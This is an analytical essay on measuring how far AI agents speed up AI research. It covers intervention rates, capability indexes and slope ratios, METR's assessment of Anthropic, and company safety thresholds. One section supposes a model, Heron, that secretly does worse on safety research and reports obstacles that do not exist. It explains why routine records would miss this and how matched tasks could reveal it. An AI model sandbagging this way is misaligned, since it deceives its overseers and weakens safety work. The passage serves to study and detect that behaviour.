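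An AI classifier also judged whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, which it grouped by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Researchers therefore usually can't leave an agent unsupervised on a task of this length. Agents could still save them a lot of time, since a researcher might spend ten minutes correcting an agent that does six hours' work.

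OpenAI's and Anthropic's success rates are not comparable. OpenAI can count a task as a success after several interventions, while Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could inflate its success rate if agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge. Its "researchers" include everyone in the research organisation, such as managers and people who build infrastructure.

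### More activity without more progress

OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

One reason is that work piles up at the next stage. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Automated review can reduce the load on human reviewers, but people still have to catch the bugs it misses. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

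Public software projects show a similar strain on reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that the median regular contributor with signs of AI use submitted about three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes that used AI, roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on three times as much code. The rate also fell to 46% of its earlier level on changes with no detected AI use, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. AI companies may review their own code differently.

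The share of work done by AI is also hard to compare over time because the work itself changes. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called it a relatively useless measure for this reason. If agents run a thousand minor checks that no one would have paid a person to do, AI's share rises, but the company's models might not improve. Even the number of researchers could change in an unexpected way. Chan and colleagues expect a company to need fewer people once AI does most of the work, but until then it might hire more, because each person can direct more agents and their judgement can't yet be replaced.

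Counts of the work AI does can also understate how much it speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work instantly, increasing that share by only five points, from 90% to 95%, raises the limit on the speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones, unless computing power becomes the limit first. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time such records look alarming, a company may have little time left to act.

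METR (2026) separates AI's contribution to research from the resulting improvement in models. Companies can observe the contribution early, but it is hard to compare with what people contributed, and reports of AI's achievements favour the successes. Improvement is closer to what matters, but no one can measure it until a better model exists. More access to companies' internal evidence doesn't remove the difficulty. When METR examined Anthropic's evidence in October 2026, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

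### Safety research in the averages

Chan and colleagues want companies to compare how much AI helps with safety research and how much it helps with capabilities research, which makes models more capable. If AI speeds up only capabilities research, a company could have less time to develop safeguards for each new level of capability. An average over all research wouldn't show this imbalance.

Suppose Heron secretly does worse work on safety research. Its company could detect this by giving it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research. Say Heron completes 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and 16% in the others.

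The company's routine records would barely show the gap. If a tenth of its tasks were safety research, its average completion rate would be 15.4% instead of 16%, and an ordinary change in workload could easily cause a difference that small. The agents' running time and spending could also look normal, because an agent that deliberately underperforms can still run for hours.

Reporting success rates separately for safety teams would help, but it might not be enough. If agents did worse on safety work, the company could reasonably conclude that the work was harder, especially if the agents had described obstacles that didn't exist. Comparing their results on matched safety and non-safety tasks could settle the question, but researchers' everyday work doesn't provide such tasks. The company would also have to repeat the comparison for each new model, which might behave differently.

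## Tracking the pace of progress across unreleased models

A company can also measure the results of its research by scoring each new model on a capability index, plotting the scores over time, and checking whether they are rising faster than they used to. If it includes unreleased models, it can see a change of pace before outsiders do. This method compares current progress with past progress, so the company still has to work out how much of any change AI caused.

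### From test scores to a slope ratio

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. A capability index gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen for its index, the ECI, and uses at least four results for each model. The calculation relies on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. A common form of the equation is

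expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link them.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the AECI to Epoch's public data, so a score of 150 on one index isn't equivalent to 150 on the other.

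Once it has the scores, the company picks a break date, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and compares the slopes:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 2 means that one year now brings as many points as two years did before.

Adding ten points to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the ratio unchanged. Stretching only the top of the scale changes it, and nobody knows exactly how far apart the top scores should be. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark, its successor scores 95% a year later, and the next model scores 99% a year after that. With the equation above, the second year's gain in capability is 2.2 times the first. If the company instead applies a normal distribution, which has a very similar shape, to the same results, the second gain is only 1.9 times the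 first.

The break date also matters, because an analyst who has already seen the scores can choose the date that gives the most striking ratio. In a study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI used a statistical criterion to accept a break only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It also tried several curves, since progress might speed up gradually. It found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

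### A jump or a lasting change

With only a few models after the break, a one-off jump can look much like a faster trend. In an invented example, Heron's company gains 10 points a year and has reached 110 by the break date. Over the next year, its staff start using four more models, two of which the company never releases.

| Months after break | Model | Score | Old trend plus a 5-point jump | New trend of 20 points a year |
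|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Released | 117.5 | 117.5 | 115 |
| 6 | Released | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 9 | Unreleased | 125 | 122.5 | 125 |
| 12 | Unreleased | 130 | 125 | 130 |

The unreleased models score 2.5 and 5 points more than a one-time jump predicts, so a lasting increase in the pace of progress is the better explanation. An outsider sees only the released models, which fit the jump perfectly, and would reasonably conclude that the company had one very good idea and then went back to its old pace.

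The ratio may not reflect this difference. If the second line has to start where the first one ends, the ratio is 2.2 for the released models alone and 2.0 for all four models. If the fit allows a jump at the break, the ratio is 1.0 for the released models and 1.7 for all four, with a jump of 2.5 points in the fit to all four. Readers therefore need to know whether the fit behind a published ratio allows a jump.

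The table dates each model from when staff could first use it. If the company instead dated the two released models by their release, six weeks later, but kept the internal dates for the other two, the ratio in the fit with a jump would rise from 1.7 to 2.1, because the later models would seem to follow the earlier ones more quickly than they did. Brinsa reports that, in its assessment of Anthropic, METR dated an unreleased model from the day most employees could use it.

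### Estimates from Anthropic's system cards

In April 2026, Anthropic was in much the same position as this outsider. Its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. If the pace changed in February, two months before the announcement, progress from then to Mythos Preview was 3.6 times as fast as before. If it changed in October 2025, progress was 1.9 times as fast. One model isn't enough to tell which date is right, or whether the faster pace will last.

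Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos Preview's above-trend result were chance and an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was much larger, and a company can't keep increasing model size that fast. When outside analysts converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview looked close to trend, though the conversion was imprecise. Todd recommended waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

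The next release, Opus 4.7, added little evidence about the pace of progress. It was about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. It also scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's calculation used only models that advanced its frontier, so the slope ratio didn't change.

By autumn, data from more models had made the estimate less fragile. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card in late September, and about 1.7 from the card for a new model in the smaller, cheaper Haiku line. He thought someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models ruled this out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

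The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't show that Anthropic sped up further that autumn, because the first figure was a minimum and the later ones included more models. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, so a figure close to 2 was available inside the company before either card.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

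The most thorough estimate so far comes from METR, whose team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

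METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline requests and redact what METR published. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

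When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters a great deal for judging whether progress has doubled.

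METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and other internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. As in the invented example, the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. However, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that the ratio could have been inflated by fitting models too closely to benchmarks or by Anthropic's relatively slow progress in earlier years.

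News coverage sometimes changed the baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's faster trend had already begun by November 2025, so its estimate doesn't imply that the pace doubled between then and November 2026.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can examine the figure of 1.9 from the AECI scores far more closely than the overall judgement of about 2. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude to refit the scores METR had plotted. When the fit included both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Placing the change of slope ten weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview,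 to give the model time to affect its successors, produced a ratio of 1.69.

These are one forum user's rough fits, but they fall inside METR's interval and differ from METR's main estimate in the direction we would expect from the invented example. dprkay suspected that Anthropic had moved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently. That is possible, but we can't distinguish it from a constant speed-up since late 2025 using a handful of scores with wide error bars.

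### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Anthropic also had a single model above the trend in April, so later models will show whether Google DeepMind's explanation is correct.

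In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported his remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements could both be true. An index can rise at its old rate while AI speeds up the research, as in the earlier case of the flat chart. AI's contribution may also have grown since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than a measured acceleration. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it refers to a series of scores.

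METR could still be right about Anthropic despite steady progress at Google DeepMind, because the companies may use AI differently and their indexes probably include different tests. OpenAI included its own version of the ECI in a report of 18 November, so three frontier companies now track progress this way.

It is less clear whether an index captures the kind of work that matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared index-based forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. The forecasts use a model's ECI score to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's.

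A gap like this wouldn't distort a slope ratio if it stayed constant, because both slopes would be wrong in the same proportion. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that holds up, an index could show progress doubling while models improved much more slowly at messy, everyday research. However, staff may give better models harder work, and some tasks in the records may be impossible, so a slowly rising success rate could hide a real improvement. Naam's findings are a good reason to take seriously METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

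### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to be a likely cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. Progress on METR's time-horizon benchmark sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch noted that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. In a later analysis, Epoch dated the start of the faster trend to September 2024 and estimated its rate at about 14 points a year.

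Frontier progress sped up in 2024, so what counts as "normal" depends heavily on the baseline. A company that now gains 28 points a year on Epoch's index is improving at 1.9 times the frontier's pace after the 2024 break and 3.5 times its pace before the break. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely in the industry's faster period.

Anthropic may not have shared in the 2024 acceleration. After METR's assessment came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued that it was OpenAI's models that sped up that year, and that they then set the pace for the industry. Anthropic's progress sped up separately in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving there later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, so nostalgebraist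 asked why they should get the credit for a similar one at Anthropic.

Epoch's scores offer some support for this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 12 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and at about the same rate from then to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI's rate rose from about 4.5 points a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to about 15 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. These rates depend on the choice of first and last models, and the early scores are especially uncertain, but the rates show no acceleration at Anthropic in 2024.

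This is a serious objection to crediting AI with all of Anthropic's acceleration. METR accepts part of it, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about why the faster pace continued. A company can scale up reinforcement learning very quickly only while the training uses a small share of the available computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from before the assessment, argued for this reason that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's faster pace, that pace should slow in much the same way. If AI assistance explains it, the pace should hold or increase as the models improve.

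### Separating AI's contribution

To estimate AI's share of the acceleration, METR had to consider what else had changed at Anthropic. Computing power and staff were already growing during the baseline period, so they could explain the acceleration only if they grew faster than before or the company got more out of them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This largely rules out the simplest version of the idea that larger training runs explain the whole trend, although an unusually large run could still have contributed to the jump at Mythos Preview. METR's finding does not settle how much of the acceleration came from additional computing power for experiments, which is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

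Hiring is harder to rule out. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counted two who mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. New researchers also take time to become useful, so people hired in 2025 could raise the pace in 2026 without a jump in headcount that year. Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. These accounts identify plausible causes but don't measure how much each contributed.

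METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this substantially uncertain and said it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about it, and much of METR's reasoning on this point is redacted.

Even if the 80% is right, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, not twice as fast. If the old rate was 1 and the current rate is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for the range METR considered plausible and for a lower AI share.

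| Speed-up over history | Speed-up over no AI if AI's share is 50% | Speed-up over no AI if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

This calculation assumes that, without AI, Anthropic would progress at least as fast as it did during the baseline. If good ideas have become much harder to find, the speed-up from AI could be larger than the table shows.

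A separate estimate of productivity uplift gives a rough check on METR's central figures. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers need an uplift of about 3.5 from AI for progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's July estimate was about 2.5, which would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. For METR's central figures to be right, either uplift must have risen substantially between July and October or the formula must somewhat understate the speedup from a given uplift, and both are plausible.

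In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the uplift must be much larger. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She assumes that AI has roughly doubled overall progress. Researchers mostly improve the efficiency of training, which is only one source of progress, so efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

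Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little thought into them. Staff surveys have such a poor record that the agreement with Cotra's figure could easily be a coincidence. Her calculation also attributes the whole doubling to AI, while METR's 80% allows for other causes and so requires less uplift.

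### Compute efficiency as a second measure

Cotra's argument depends on compute efficiency, which is how much performance a company gets from a given amount of computing power. To measure it, a company picks a level of performance and records each year how much computing power it needs to train a model to that level. This separates gains due to better methods from gains due to larger training runs, while a capability index combines the two.

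An acceleration should also be clearer in efficiency than in the overall rate of progress. In the earlier example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress raises the yearly gain to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. A training run that took 1,000 units of computing a year ago would then take 37 units instead of the usual 333.

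A company can also measure efficiency without waiting for its next big model, by testing new methods in small training runs. But some methods that work well in small runs don't work well in large ones. The result also depends on the chosen level of performance, because a method might help a lot with easy text and very little with hard mathematics. Measuring efficiency would help with only part of the attribution, because it can't show whether AI or people found the improvements.

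OpenAI has published data that come close to such a measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses results for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from very large amounts of text. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

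That doesn't mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. A larger pretraining run lowers the loss even if the methods stay the same, so measuring a change in efficiency would also require knowing how much computing each model used. The earlier rate was also very low. Companies were moving towards reinforcement learning during those years, and if OpenAI put most of its additional computing there, part of the later fall in loss could be pretraining catching up.

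The result is still relevant to the dispute about Anthropic. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so more of it doesn't directly lower this loss. The late arrival of reasoning models therefore can't explain what changed at OpenAI in early 2026. Outsiders would need to know how much computing went into each of the 13 models to find out whether the change came from better methods, and whether AI helped to find them.

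## When a measured acceleration counts as crossing a threshold

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet reached its AI research threshold, METR thought it plausibly had, and Cotra thought it probably had. Their estimates of the pace of progress differed less than their conclusions did. Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's definition, which requires comparing the current pace with two others that nobody can measure exactly.

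### Thresholds at three companies

A company can define a threshold by a model's abilities or by how much the company's progress has sped up. It can test abilities before the model does any real research. A speedup takes months to appear, but measuring it doesn't depend on tests that may already be too easy for models.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is if it determines that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to research automation.

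The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also sets two levels for AI research. Companies revise these documents often, so other versions may differ.

| Company and date | Level | Condition | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Full substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Ability |
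| Anthropic, July 2026 | Dramatic acceleration | Progress is twice as fast as two baselines, plausibly because of AI | Effect, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect on researchers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Either |
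| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Ability |

The same acceleration could count as crossing a threshold at one company but not at another. A company progressing twice as fast as in 2024 would be far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level, but it might have passed the High level long before. The High level is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant. If each assistant is worth as much as one more researcher, this doubles the company's labour, but with a fixed number of chips and equal weights on labour and computing, progress would be only 41% faster. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, so Google DeepMind has to decide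 what "substantially" means.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026 for cyber capability, which is a separate category. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. That is relevant to the High level, but OpenAI announced it as a goal it had met, not as a threshold designation. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up in October suggests it didn't think it had reached its acceleration level.

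### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic added its first AI research threshold in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both with a single working definition, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

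This test compared one model's ability with the progress made in a fixed past period. It did not specify how much computing power the model would have. A company in 2026 has far more chips than any company had in 2018, so it might repeat two years of that progress in one year with only modest help from AI.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two routes in the current policy. The second route replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the present rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic had to observe or expect progress at twice that rate, and it had to be plausible that AI was responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Because acceleration was a separate route, a company could cross the threshold while people still did some of the research.

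Version 3.4 added a second comparison in July. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest rate that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. It must also seem likely that a continuing trend would lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could lead" there.

The table applies the April and July definitions to Heron's company, with rates in index points a year. It assumes that the old rate was the fastest over any extended period before AI helped, and that the company meets the other conditions.

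| Situation | Old rate | Rate now | Rate now without AI | April definition | July definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far more chips and staff | 10 | 20 | 16 | Not met | Not met |
| Scarcer ideas | 10 | 10 | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Only AI has changed | 10 | 20 | 10 | Met | Met |

The two definitions give different results only when ideas have become scarcer. Anthropic justifies the July change by arguing that AI's contribution may keep offsetting the slowdown from other causes, in which case there is no particular reason to expect progress to take off. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this has been hard to define.

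I find no flaw in that argument for the purpose Anthropic gives.

The change has a drawback, though. A company whose pace would halve without AI depends heavily on its models, and if good ideas became easier to find again, its progress could speed up very quickly. Another Anthropic threshold, for misaligned models with extensive access to sensitive systems, covers some of the danger of that dependence.

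The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because the definition became stricter on 8 July, a week before the date covered by the August risk report, when Anthropic's estimate of the speedup from AI was already close to twofold. However, Anthropic described the change in a separate section of that report, and the change didn't decide the report's conclusion. Anthropic said that AI made its research less than twice as fast as it would otherwise be, which wouldn't have met the April definition either. The July wording would matter if the estimated speedup rose above twofold while progress remained less than twice as fast as in the past.

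### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's case in August addressed both routes. Its evidence on substitution included Model 2's CoBench score, which was well below what Anthropic would expect from a model that could fully replace its research staff. On acceleration, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the report, says Anthropic's evidence showed that capabilities were growing faster than a straight line, but not at double the rate from before AI helped.

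The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

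METR was right about the wording. If a company's models used to gain 13.6 points a year on a capability index, an acceleration of 1.97 means 26.8 points a year and an acceleration of 2 means 27.2. Anthropic had wide error bars even on a 1.5-point difference between two models, so it could not detect a difference of 0.4 points a year. The public statement may well have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below the threshold.

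METR concluded in November that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", by which METR appears to mean the twofold acceleration. This is a weaker claim than saying they had crossed it, and is close to what Anthropic had written privately. They disagreed more about what the public should have been told than about the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Under Anthropic's policy, he and the chief executive make the final decision on a risk report. Cotra reports that, at about the same time, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the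 threshold.

A company also has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 applies once Anthropic determines that the condition holds, so an estimate of "just below two, plausibly above" doesn't trigger it. With an estimate of 1.97, staff would have struggled to make the positive case that Anthropic's October 2024 rules required. In August, OpenAI took the more cautious approach of restricting Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capability.

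### What 1.9 and 80% imply

The day after METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed, in her own opinion and not METR's, to have already crossed its threshold. She summarised the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of research automation. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

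Her conclusion depends on which rates one compares. METR's main index analysis put current progress at 1.9 times the old rate, and its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate is 1, the increase is 0.9, of which AI accounts for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18. This gives three possible answers:

- Current progress compared with the old rate is 1.9 ÷ 1 = 1.9.
- The old rate plus AI's contribution alone is 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.
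- Current progress compared with progress without AI is 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.61.

The middle figure, 1.72, shows how fast progress would be if AI's contribution were the only change. Anthropic's policy instead compares the total pace with both the old rate and the rate expected without AI, so the relevant figures are 1.9 and 1.61. The policy also requires that AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and AI's 80% share of the increase easily satisfies that condition.

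On these figures, Anthropic's progress is slightly less than twice the old rate and well below twice the rate without AI. With METR's overall judgement of about two instead of 1.9, it reaches the first threshold, but progress is still only 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, total progress would have to reach 2.67 times the old rate to be twice as fast as progress without AI.

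The second comparison is much harder to meet if AI's share of the increase is lower. If AI caused half of the increase, progress could never be twice as fast as it would be without AI, because other causes would still produce the other half. Cotra's reading therefore holds only if AI's share is high or the definition relies mainly on the historical comparison. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold as written, however fast its models are improving.

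The 1.61 figure could also be too low if good ideas have become harder to find. If Anthropic had to stop using AI today, its researchers would face harder problems than those at a company that had never used AI and had made less progress. Their pace might then be below the old rate. At a current pace of 1.9, their pace without AI would have to be 0.95 or lower for the speed-up to reach two. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which of these two companies to use as the baseline.

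### Choosing the baseline

The historical comparison also has a problem, because Anthropic's policy requires a baseline without significant AI contributions. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. If AI had already made progress 10% faster over that period as a whole, the rate without AI would have been about 0.91 times the measured baseline. Current progress would then be 2.09 times the rate without AI, which moves the main estimate from just below two to just above it. The comparison with today's rate without AI would rise only to about 1.74.

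Anthropic's policy also leaves unclear whose past progress counts. It refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" and to the fastest extended rate the company has observed, which could mean the rate for its own models or for the whole industry's. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year before the recent acceleration, while OpenAI's gained about 15 in their faster period. Applying the ratio of 1.9 to Anthropic's old rate gives about 23 points a year, which is only 1.5 times OpenAI's rate. The calculation is rough because METR measured the ratio on Anthropic's index, not Epoch's, but the result is close to the 1.4 METR found when it included models from all developers.

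METR measured progress in index points, while Anthropic's policy uses effective computing power to illustrate a doubling in the pace of progress, as an 81-fold yearly gain instead of a 9-fold one. The two measures agree only if each index point takes the same proportional increase in effective computing power. If points at the top of the scale take a larger increase, progress has sped up by more than a factor of 1.9 on the policy's measure, and if they take a smaller one, by less.

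Finally, the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. A model's effect on research shows up mainly in its successors, so it makes sense for a company to act on what it expects. But the policy doesn't say how soon an expected doubling must occur. If Anthropic thinks it "may imminently meet" the threshold, it is arguably already close to expecting a doubling. A narrower reading would count only the effect of models already in use. If Heron's company had been required to act in February on what it expected Heron to do for Osprey, Heron's designation in May would have come months earlier.

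Under the July wording, it also matters whether the acceleration is likely to continue. As Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's pace should slow if it came mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning. The public evidence partly supports both expectations.

Cotra's conclusion seems too strong, and METR's "plausible" better describes what outsiders can conclude. The historical comparison is close to even, and the comparison with today's rate without AI probably falls short unless AI's share is well above 80% or ideas have become considerably harder to find.

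### Low risk despite a possible crossing

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. That risk could be low even if the threshold had been crossed, because a faster pace is not in itself a catastrophe. The policy associates the threshold with dangers such as states stealing a powerful model, employees misusing it, or the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. A company can double its pace with models that still need people to choose the research and check the results.

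Anthropic seems to have been in roughly that position. Brinsa reports that METR's account mainly describes AI helping people with research, although staff saw early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. This probably explains some of the gap between the two judgements. Crossing the threshold would then be more a warning about later models than a finding about those already in use.

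If a company doubles its pace of progress, it does in six months what used to take a year, and six months is the longest interval Anthropic allows between risk reports. A judgement that the company's models were low-risk in July therefore provides limited reassurance about its models the following January.

If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed the threshold, it would class the model as "highly capable". It has committed to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. If competitors are close behind but have strong safety measures, it has committed to match those measures. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close and their safety measures are weak. Anthropic recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry at this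 threshold, including security against well-resourced states, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

### Earlier warning signs and red lines

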